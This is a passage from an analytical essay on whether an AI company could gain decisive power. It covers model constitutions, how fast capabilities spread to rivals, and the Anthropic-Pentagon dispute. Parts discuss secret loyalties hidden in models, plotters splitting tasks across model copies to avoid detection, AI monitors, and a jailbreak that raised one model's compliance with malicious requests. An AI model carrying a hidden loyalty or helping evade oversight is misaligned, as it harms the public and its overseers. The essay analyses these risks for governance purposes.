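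In ordinary cases, Claude is supposed to weigh these against other considerations, including how much power is at stake and whether the harm would be reversible. But Claude must never help a person or group try to seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control, whatever the argument.

These rules leave two gaps that a company leader could exploit. First, the constitution covers Anthropic's main, generally available models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. Second, Claude may refuse an order, but it may not use deception or sabotage to resist correction by Anthropic's legitimate processes, so it may not prevent the company from training a successor that would accept the order. If someone at Anthropic bypassed the official process, or the process itself involved extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help, but it still should not deceive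 anyone, commit sabotage or resist retraining. A leader who had taken control of the process could therefore still try to train a more obedient version.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The 2025 version ruled out using OpenAI's models for mass manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. It also barred models from pursuing aims of their own, including increasing OpenAI's revenue and gathering computing power. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, of which human agency is the closest to Anthropic's concern about power. The new version is based on faithfulness to what people intend, within firm limits that OpenAI sets.

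Both documents are public, so outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with them, but each company wrote its own rules and can change them. PowerBench found that models often help with requests to take power from others, but it couldn't test the versions that a company's leaders use. The written rules are good evidence of what the companies say they want, but much weaker evidence of what an internal model would do for the company's chief executive.

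### Obeying the law instead of the company

Cotra proposes to take some of this choice away from the companies by requiring them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. They would also need internal controls that make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do something different. A third party would check that they had complied.

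A chief executive might ask his AI to build a secret loyalty to him into a model the company is about to sell to the army. An AI that puts the company first might agree if he persuaded it that the company would benefit, but one that puts the law first should recognise the request as fraud or worse and refuse. If he then tried to train a more obedient version, he would need other people's approval, and the attempt would leave a record for the outside inspectors.

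The inspectors would have the hardest job. They would learn very little from reading the company's rules, because a hidden instruction wouldn't appear there. They would have to see the training data, find out who had changed what, and make sure the model in use was the one they had examined. Even then they might miss a well-hidden loyalty, since nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably.

The law also lets a company do many things that could lead to a Hyperpower, such as buying up chips, outspending its opponents in an election and refusing to sell its best model. An AI that obeyed the law would help with all of these. It would stop a coup more readily than a slow accumulation of influence, at least until its owner had enough influence to change the law.

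Linch, a commenter on Cotra's post, thinks it more likely that the government will partly or fully nationalise AI companies, and that the executive branch will then control the details of what the models are trained to do. In that case, the official who decides what counts as lawful might be the person the model should refuse.

### Can a model's character be the defence?

Barak agrees with the aims of Claude's constitution on power, and considers good character an important part of making AI safe. But he thinks relying on good character to prevent a power grab is "doomed to fail".

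One of his reasons is that a model would need more freedom to act than he wants it to have. He believes Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance were good for civil liberties, but he wouldn't want an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself when to reveal classified information. He finds it undemocratic for a company to build AI that can make such decisions.

Models also have too little information about their situation. A human official can go home, talk to the neighbours and read the news, but a model on a secure military network may have access only to its assigned task, which could look harmless even if it is part of a coup. The armed forces will also want AI that follows predictable rules, so Barak expects strong pressure to give them versions that refuse fewer requests.

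Barak would rather use AI to improve oversight. An AI monitor can read every document, so nobody can hide wrongdoing from it in a large volume of paperwork. Its owners can erase its memory afterwards, which makes it safer to show it secrets. He also wants legislators, courts, journalists and citizens to have strong AI, so that they can keep up with a government that uses it. The same tools could help a company's board supervise its chief executive, as long as the chief executive can't choose what the monitor sees.

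Refusing to do something takes much less autonomy than trying to stop it. An AI that declines to disable an audit log doesn't have to leak anything, contact the police or decide who should govern. People still decide whether to disable the log, including the next person asked to do it.

Refusal also often takes less context. A model can see that a request to conceal a loyalty from the buyer is improper without knowing the whole plot, just as a bank clerk can refuse to forge a signature without knowing what the money is for. Claude's constitution asks mainly for this kind of refusal, so Barak's objection to an AI Snowden doesn't really count against it.

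His point about context is harder to answer when the plotter is careful. The plotter can divide the work into small requests and give each one to a separate copy of the model. One copy writes code that updates a drone's software, another tests remote access and a third shortens the list of people who receive alerts. Each request could come from an honest engineer. The model would be useless if it refused all such requests, but if it accepted them all, it might help with a coup without ever having had a chance to object.

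An AI monitor with access to all three requests would be more likely to detect the pattern. It would also need someone to report to, and if that person were the chief executive, the monitor's vigilance and the other models' good character would help little.

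## How fast capabilities spread to competitors

A company can become a Hyperpower only if it can stop rivals and governments from quickly getting AI as good as its own. So far, no AI company has kept a clear lead for long. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI pulled ahead in 2024, when its progress roughly doubled in speed, and that Anthropic overtook it after a similar speed-up that began in late 2025.

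### How followers catch up

Followers can start from whatever anyone has published. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much this helps by training small models with public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a developer using only public methods and data needed about 1/44 as much compute in 2025 as in 2019 for the same result.

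Other knowledge spreads when employees leave to join or start a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and an engineer who takes no documents with her still remembers which experiments failed.

A follower can also train its model on the leader's outputs (distillation), which saves much of the work of creating good training data. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Anthropic also says they get around US export controls by smuggling chips and renting computing power abroad. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

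Catching up also gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, even if chips don't get cheaper, a training run that costs the leader $100 million would cost a follower about $17 million a year later and $3 million the year after that. According to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI from at most a year earlier.

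Sometimes it helps competitors just to know that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, without publishing the full method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in a similar way. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 came out 130 days after the first closed model that scored as well.

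### AI as a normal technology

Rivals may not even need to match the leader's model. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that using a technology brings much more power than inventing it. Developers have to turn a new AI method into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work to adopt them, which is usually slow. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because their owners first had to reorganise buildings and jobs designed around steam engines.

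Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and point out that people have mostly gained it through better tools. An AI company's opponents can use AI tools too. The company would have to win over one industry after another, which would give competitors, courts and regulators time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that trying to keep AI out of the wrong hands could concentrate power in a few companies. They would rather make society better at withstanding misuse.

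*AI 2027* forecasts superintelligence much sooner than *AI as Normal Technology* does, but the two teams wrote a joint article in November 2025. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. The normal-technology argument is therefore mostly about the years before AGI, and it is reassuring only if many of those years are left.

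The argument is weakest when an AI company is its own customer. A ministry may take years to adopt a new AI system, but the company can use a new model for research as soon as training ends. A hacker doesn't need the target to adopt anything either, and slow adoption could leave the target without AI to defend it. Anthropic expects armed forces to field new AI capabilities within weeks, although it made this prediction while arguing for urgent action.

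### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most measurements of how fast capabilities spread compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. Raschka measures how long before an open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on the same scale.

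On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November, but the lag kept growing because no better open-weight model followed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

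This calculation shows how old Kimi's level of capability is, but it doesn't predict how long open-weight developers will take to match today's best closed model. Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points, 31 more than Kimi. Kimi is only 14 points ahead of Ergo, and Raschka puts those two about three months apart.

The lag in cybersecurity is roughly twice as long. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at hacking as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

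*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how a model will handle new work.

Estimates of the lag can be quite different even for the same model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, scored almost as well as GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches V3 with a model almost ten months older, the widest gap on its chart. DeepSeek released R1 a few weeks after V3, and the lag fell to about four months by Raschka's method.

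Open-weight models have improved a great deal since 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 on a set of four benchmarks and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, according to SemiAnalysis. But their lag behind closed models in general capability has not clearly shrunk since early 2025. The table compares several estimates of this lag. One of them, from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), uses data from the testing organisation METR on the length of tasks that models can complete.

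| Who measured it | What the tests covered | When | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 2026 | 4.4 |
| Raschka | General capability | December 2026 | 3 |
| AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6–10 |
| AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | 2026 | 4–7 |
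| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 |

Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But a similar forecast has already failed. A popular chart discussed in Dborin's *Prediction* implied that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, yet Raschka found Kimi 93 days behind on that day.

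### The models that nobody can buy

All these comparisons leave out the closed companies' unreleased models. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) how good some of Anthropic's were. He was responding to OpenAI, which had published similar data two weeks earlier. The table shows scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as listed in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

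| Model | 2026 | Could the public use it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Yes | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | Yes | 174.6 |
| Anthropic internal model | August | No | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Yes | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model | September | No | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Yes | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model | November | No | 186.3 |
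| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes | 176.4 |

In September, Anthropic already had an internal model better than the one it released in November. If Kimi matches Fable 5.1 on this index too, it is about 5 points behind Anthropic's best public model but 12 points behind its best internal one.

From June to November, Anthropic's best public score rose by about 1.9 points a month. At that pace, the 7-point gap between those two Anthropic models means the internal one was roughly three to four months ahead. If open-weight developers stay three months behind the public models, they might need six or seven months to match the internal model.

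That is a much longer lead than three months, but there is no sign that Anthropic has suddenly widened it. Lifland (*Seth Lifland's Shortform*, 2026) points out that the internal model's advantage over Fable 5.2 is about the same as the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. A commenter replied that this was on trend.

A company trying to become a Hyperpower would have to outrun other frontier companies as well as open-weight developers. On Anthropic's index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower in November than Opus 5.5 had in September, which suggests that OpenAI was a couple of months behind. But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. OpenAI also has a better unreleased model that Anthropic has no score for, so nobody can make the most important comparison, which is between the two companies' best models.

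### A downloaded model without the chips

Even if competitors could download the leader's best model, they would need computers to run it. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a single copy fills the memory of about 14 Nvidia H100 chips. A hospital could rent that many chips, but not enough to run an AI workforce of millions.

If a leader has a million chips and a follower has 50,000, the leader can run 20 times as many copies of the same model, so it can do far more research and replace many more workers. Free models therefore do little to stop a company whose power comes from the size of its AI workforce, but several other frontier companies have enough chips to compete with it.

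Compute matters less for hacking, where a few copies of a model can be enough. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A capability like this could spread to many attackers and defenders even if one company had most of the chips.

The leader can also limit who uses its models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. If a company keeps a model entirely to itself, nobody else can distil it.

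However, keeping a model secret costs a company money. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the long-term contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because companies need revenue to attract investment. He also thinks closed companies could pull ahead by training on user feedback. A company that hides its best model gets neither revenue nor feedback from it, so it would need another way to pay for the next one.

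### Do ideas leak faster than chips?

Kaplan's article also attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which suggests that a lead may consist largely of them. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use that number as a threshold for frontier models. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding it in a single training run, 机器之心 reports.

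Even so, a company with 10²⁶ operations might not be able to build the best model. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for creating training data and for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. A commenter replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have used more compute.

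In May, Anthropic had written in *2028* that most improvements in AI had historically come from using more compute, though the two statements may cover different periods. If compute matters most, a follower needs a lot of money and time to catch up, and governments can see the leader's data centres. If ideas matter most, a follower could catch up quickly after a leak, but until then governments might not know how far ahead the leader is.

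Companies can hide some of their progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since around February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI didn't publish the figures until November. Customers could use some of the resulting models before then, and METR found no equally large speed-up in their overall capability.

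OpenAI and Anthropic both treat such information as valuable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledging that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

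Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, although it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, its secrets have given it some advantage. But secrecy hasn't kept such gains at one company. Anthropic's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in 2026, according to 机器之心. Employees may have carried ideas from one company to the other, or both companies may have made the same discoveries or got better chips.

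Good ideas can also take a while to spread. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 came from the same large-scale training in reasoning that had sped up OpenAI in 2024. If so, OpenAI had about a year of faster progress before Anthropic got the full benefit. That didn't give OpenAI a lasting lead, but a year's head start could be enough to give a company one during an intelligence explosion.

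Leaked methods would help other large companies most, because some methods help much only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a model design that multiplies training efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A university that can only do small runs would gain very little from this design, while a rival frontier company could gain a lot. The spread of ideas therefore protects well against a Hyperpower only if several companies have enough compute to use them.

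The spread of capabilities to competitors makes it harder for one company to gain sole control, but AI that automates research could weaken this protection before anyone builds AGI. Fewer people would understand the company's newest methods, and the AIs doing the research couldn't leave to work for a competitor. Ideas would still leak, but a three-month delay would set rivals back further than it does today.

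### Making companies sell what they use

Cotra's proposed law requiring companies to sell any model they use internally would spread capabilities to competitors faster. Anthropic, for example, would have to sell its best internal model or stop using it.

A company could easily get around a badly written version of the rule by charging a price nobody would pay or selling only a few hours of use a week, so the law would need to cover price and capacity. The leader could also still run more copies than a rival with fewer chips. Cotra says a third party would have to verify compliance. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Those evaluators could check which models the staff use.

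The most obvious drawback is misuse. If a company had to sell a model as soon as its researchers started using it, criminals might get access before anyone had tested it properly. The law could let the company add safeguards or sell the most dangerous version only to approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But those safeguards might prevent rivals from using the model for some research, and the company would have an incentive to exaggerate the danger.

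Selling access is still safer than releasing the weights, because the company can block a customer who misuses the model, while nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded. The AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. In a test by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

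Cotra's rule could also leave the leader less time for safety work. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft, according to 机器之心. If Anthropic is two months ahead, it can wait six weeks and stay ahead, but if it were level with its competitors, the delay would put it six weeks behind unless they waited too.

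### Locking in a national lead

Anthropic's *2028* proposes slowing the spread of AI capabilities to China. It estimates that the United States and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier AI. To do so, they would stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other countries, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and make distillation harder. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to another study it cites, tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

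Anthropic argues that a close race with China would pressure companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also points to weaker safety practices in China, where only 3 of the 13 leading AI companies had published any safety test results by 2025. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

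A lead over China would not necessarily give Anthropic more time for safety work, because its closest competitor, OpenAI, is American and could still overtake it within months. The American companies would also have to agree to slow down. Anthropic would also profit from the policy, since it would have fewer foreign competitors and better protection against distillation.

The main drawback of a national lead is that it would remove some of the competition that could prevent a Hyperpower. In Anthropic's preferred future for 2028, the few companies at the frontier are all American. If one of them then pulled ahead, no foreign developer would have a comparable model. The policy also conflicts with Cotra's rule, because Chinese companies can distil a model that anyone can buy. Lawmakers could allow sales only to the United States and its allies, which would preserve competition among American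 companies but leave other countries dependent on them.

The best open-weight model is Chinese, so open-weight users would quickly be affected if Chinese developers could no longer keep up. Those users would have to rely on models like Ergo, which in December was about six months behind the best public closed models, while Kimi was about three months behind.

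## Whether governments and coalitions could stop a company

If one company pulled far ahead, everyone it threatened would have a reason to unite against it, but they would have to unite in time. In the "escape velocity" model, which came out of the August 2026 argument about Anthropic, the company's growth is in a race with its opponents' response.

### A race measured in months

The model in *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* has four variables. Two are the company's power and how fast that power is growing. The other two describe the company's opponents. "Coalescability" is their readiness to set aside their rivalries and act together, and counterpower is how much they could do to the company if they acted together.

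The post gives no figures, but invented ones can show how such a race might go. Suppose the company will be too strong to stop after T months. Its opponents need D months to detect the threat, A months to agree and X months to act. They are in time if:

D + A + X < T

| Case | Detect (D) | Agree (A) | Act (X) | Total | Too strong after (T) | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow company | 10 | 6 | 5 | 21 | 24 | Opponents, by 3 months |
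| Company twice as fast | 10 | 6 | 5 | 21 | 12 | Company, by 9 months |
| Fast company, prepared government | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 | Opponents, by 5 months |

A temporary measure can give a company's opponents more time to act. Suppose officials in the second case freeze the company's chip purchases as soon as they notice the threat in month 10, and this cuts its growth to a sixth of its earlier speed. The company's last two months of growth would then take twelve. It would become too strong to stop in month 22, one month after its opponents had acted.

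Opponents need to act in time and be strong enough to stop the company. The company could also lengthen the second stage by lobbying or by offering some coalition members a separate deal.

Ten months is a realistic guess for how long detection would take. OpenAI took about nine months to publish the figures that showed its pretraining speeding up in 2026. The post suggests watching companies' recurring revenue and countries' shares of AI compute. Revenue is easy to follow, but it wouldn't reveal a company that kept its best model for its own research.

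The model draws on military history. Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan expanded faster than their opponents could coordinate, and lost after their expansion slowed. Even the United States and the Soviet Union fought Hitler together. But coalitions can take a long time to work, and some never do. France's enemies formed seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815 before they defeated Napoleon. In ancient China, the state of Qin had conquered its six main rivals by 221 BC, after their alliances against it repeatedly broke up.

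### What a government can use

A company's own government is its most dangerous opponent, because it has legal authority over the company's buildings, staff and money. It could use:

- Antitrust law, to break up a company or stop it from buying rivals. This is slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won its first ruling in August 2024.
- Procurement, by refusing to buy from the company and pressing contractors to do the same.
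- Emergency production powers. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government orders first, though it is less clear that he could use it to change how a model behaves.
- Control of chips and electricity. Officials could block chip deliveries or have a data centre disconnected from the grid, although some data centres generate their own power.
- Nationalisation, which normally requires a law and compensation for the owners. President Truman seized most of the American steel industry in April 1952 to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so.
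- Arrest. In October 2003 Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then its richest man, and a state company later took over most of his oil business.

Some of these powers work very fast when the company obeys. Anthropic complied within a day with the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), so the last stage of the race took hours instead of months. But the government relied on Anthropic's own staff to switch off the two models the order covered. If a company's leader refused, the government would have to send people to the company's data centres.

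### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

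Dario Amodei explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and technology. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over military decisions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* gives a stronger version of this argument, which is that a vendor able to withhold or change critical technology poses a risk to the armed forces even when it does not intend sabotage.

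On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

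Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that day, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

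The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic discussed its new Mythos model with senior White House officials, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had started using it.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair process. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

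Anthropic lost in the other court, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the second designation. They gave more weight to the Pentagon's freedom to obtain AI during a war than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

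Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. That rules out remote sabotage by the company, but a model could still refuse a task because of its training.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

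Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. It was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI by June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

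### Who had power over whom?

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon could make the other accept its terms. The government did more damage, since Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. But the company's revenue kept growing quickly, so the loss didn't come close to putting it out of business.

The escape velocity post said that Anthropic had prevailed because its technology was indispensable. It was written before the company lost in September and the Pentagon nearly finished replacing Claude. Hegseth's remark about other vendors proved more accurate, since Anthropic could refuse his terms but couldn't stop him from buying a similar model elsewhere.

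Replacing Anthropic took about seven months, even though several capable suppliers were competing for the work. If Anthropic had been the only company with a model that good, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms, take the model by force or manage without it. The outcome therefore depended less on the government's legal powers than on the small gap between Anthropic and its rivals.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was also an odd test of whether a government can restrain a company, because Anthropic was trying to limit what the government could do. A government can use the same powers that could stop a Hyperpower to punish a firm that refuses to help with surveillance. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply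 Risk Ban*.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, who expected the June order to make companies spend their time "competing for political favors". Companies that fear arbitrary punishment also have a reason to hide how good their best models are, which would make a real threat harder to detect.

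### Three monopolies from history

The East India Company probably came closer than any other company to being a Hyperpower. It gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and by the early 1800s it had a private army of roughly 200,000. In 1780 three of the strongest Indian powers, the Marathas, Mysore and Hyderabad, joined forces against it. Within about two years, the company had made separate terms with Hyderabad and the Marathas. It later conquered Mysore and the Marathas one at a time.

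The British Parliament kept the power to overrule the East India Company. It began to regulate the company in 1773, ended most of its trade monopoly in 1813 and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, after a huge rebellion. The company resembles the AI company in this scenario because it was private, had its own army and many allies in Parliament, and overpowered several states. But its soldiers were in India, and it depended on a British charter and the British navy, so it never threatened the British government. An AI company might likewise dominate weak countries long before it could defy the US government.

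Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining by around 1880. It demanded secret discounts from railways that its competitors also relied on, much as a dominant AI company might use its control of compute. When an Ohio court ordered the oil trust to dissolve in 1892, its owners eventually reorganised it in New Jersey. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court broke it into 34 companies.

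The breakup of Standard Oil shows that a government can defeat a very rich company that controls something the whole economy needs. However, oil refining does not speed up its own improvement. New competitors had already taken much of Standard Oil's market by 1911, so a five-year lawsuit was fast enough. A company that needed only a year to become too strong to stop would have done so before the trial began.

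The best-known case of one group having a decisive technology to itself is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, though that group was a state rather than a company. American leaders knew that others would eventually get the bomb, yet they did not use their head start to rule the world. They had only about 50 bombs in 1948, the Soviet army was strong in Europe, and the American public had just been through a world war. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology, which the Soviet Union rejected.

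A country with a temporary advantage may be unwilling or unable to exploit it fully. But unlike a bomb, an AI workforce could govern a city as well as destroy it, and could build more weapons. In the 1940s, the leaders who decided how to use the atomic bomb were elected and answered to Congress and the voters. A chief executive who had already hidden his plans from his board might decide differently.

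### Sabotage as a deterrent

Foreign governments may act against the company before its own government does. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres.

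The threat works only if rivals can recognise a dangerous project in time. They can easily see large data centres, but not algorithms. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than the threshold in California's SB 53, so a decisive advance might not require an unusually large or visible training run. An international inspection body of the kind Sam Altman favours could help if companies let the inspectors in.

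Bombing an American data centre would also be an attack on the United States, whoever owned the building. China might hesitate to risk a nuclear war if it was unsure whether the company was about to become unstoppable. If the company had copies of its model in many countries, destroying one site would achieve little.

Deterrence may do more good indirectly. If a company's project made a foreign attack likely, the company's own government would have a strong reason to inspect or stop the project. But the government might instead protect the company as a national champion, for fear that China would get ahead.

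### If officials need the company's AI

All this assumes that officials can act against the company without seriously harming their own countries. They might not be able to if the company's AI defended their networks. If only that company's model could stop attacks by equally capable AI, a government that banned it would expose its own hospitals, banks and armed forces to those attacks.

Holding a copy of the company's model would help a government, because it could keep using the model during a dispute and lose only future versions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't shut down the versions of Claude that the Pentagon had already deployed. A copy is useful while AI improves slowly, but during an intelligence explosion, a six-month-old model might be almost useless against the company's newest one. Any secret loyalty in the model would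 also be in the government's copy.

Segal wants a predictable balance of power between AI companies and the state and thinks none exists yet. The Pentagon dispute supports his view, since both sides had to go to court to learn the limits of their power. The easiest protection is probably a second supplier that officials have already tested and can switch to within weeks.

### If the state becomes the danger

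Seizing a dangerous company might just give its power to someone else. Davidson and colleagues warn that even without robot soldiers, AI loyal to a head of state could help him with surveillance, censorship and targeting opponents. If AI could also do the work of people on strike, protesters would lose one of their strongest forms of leverage.

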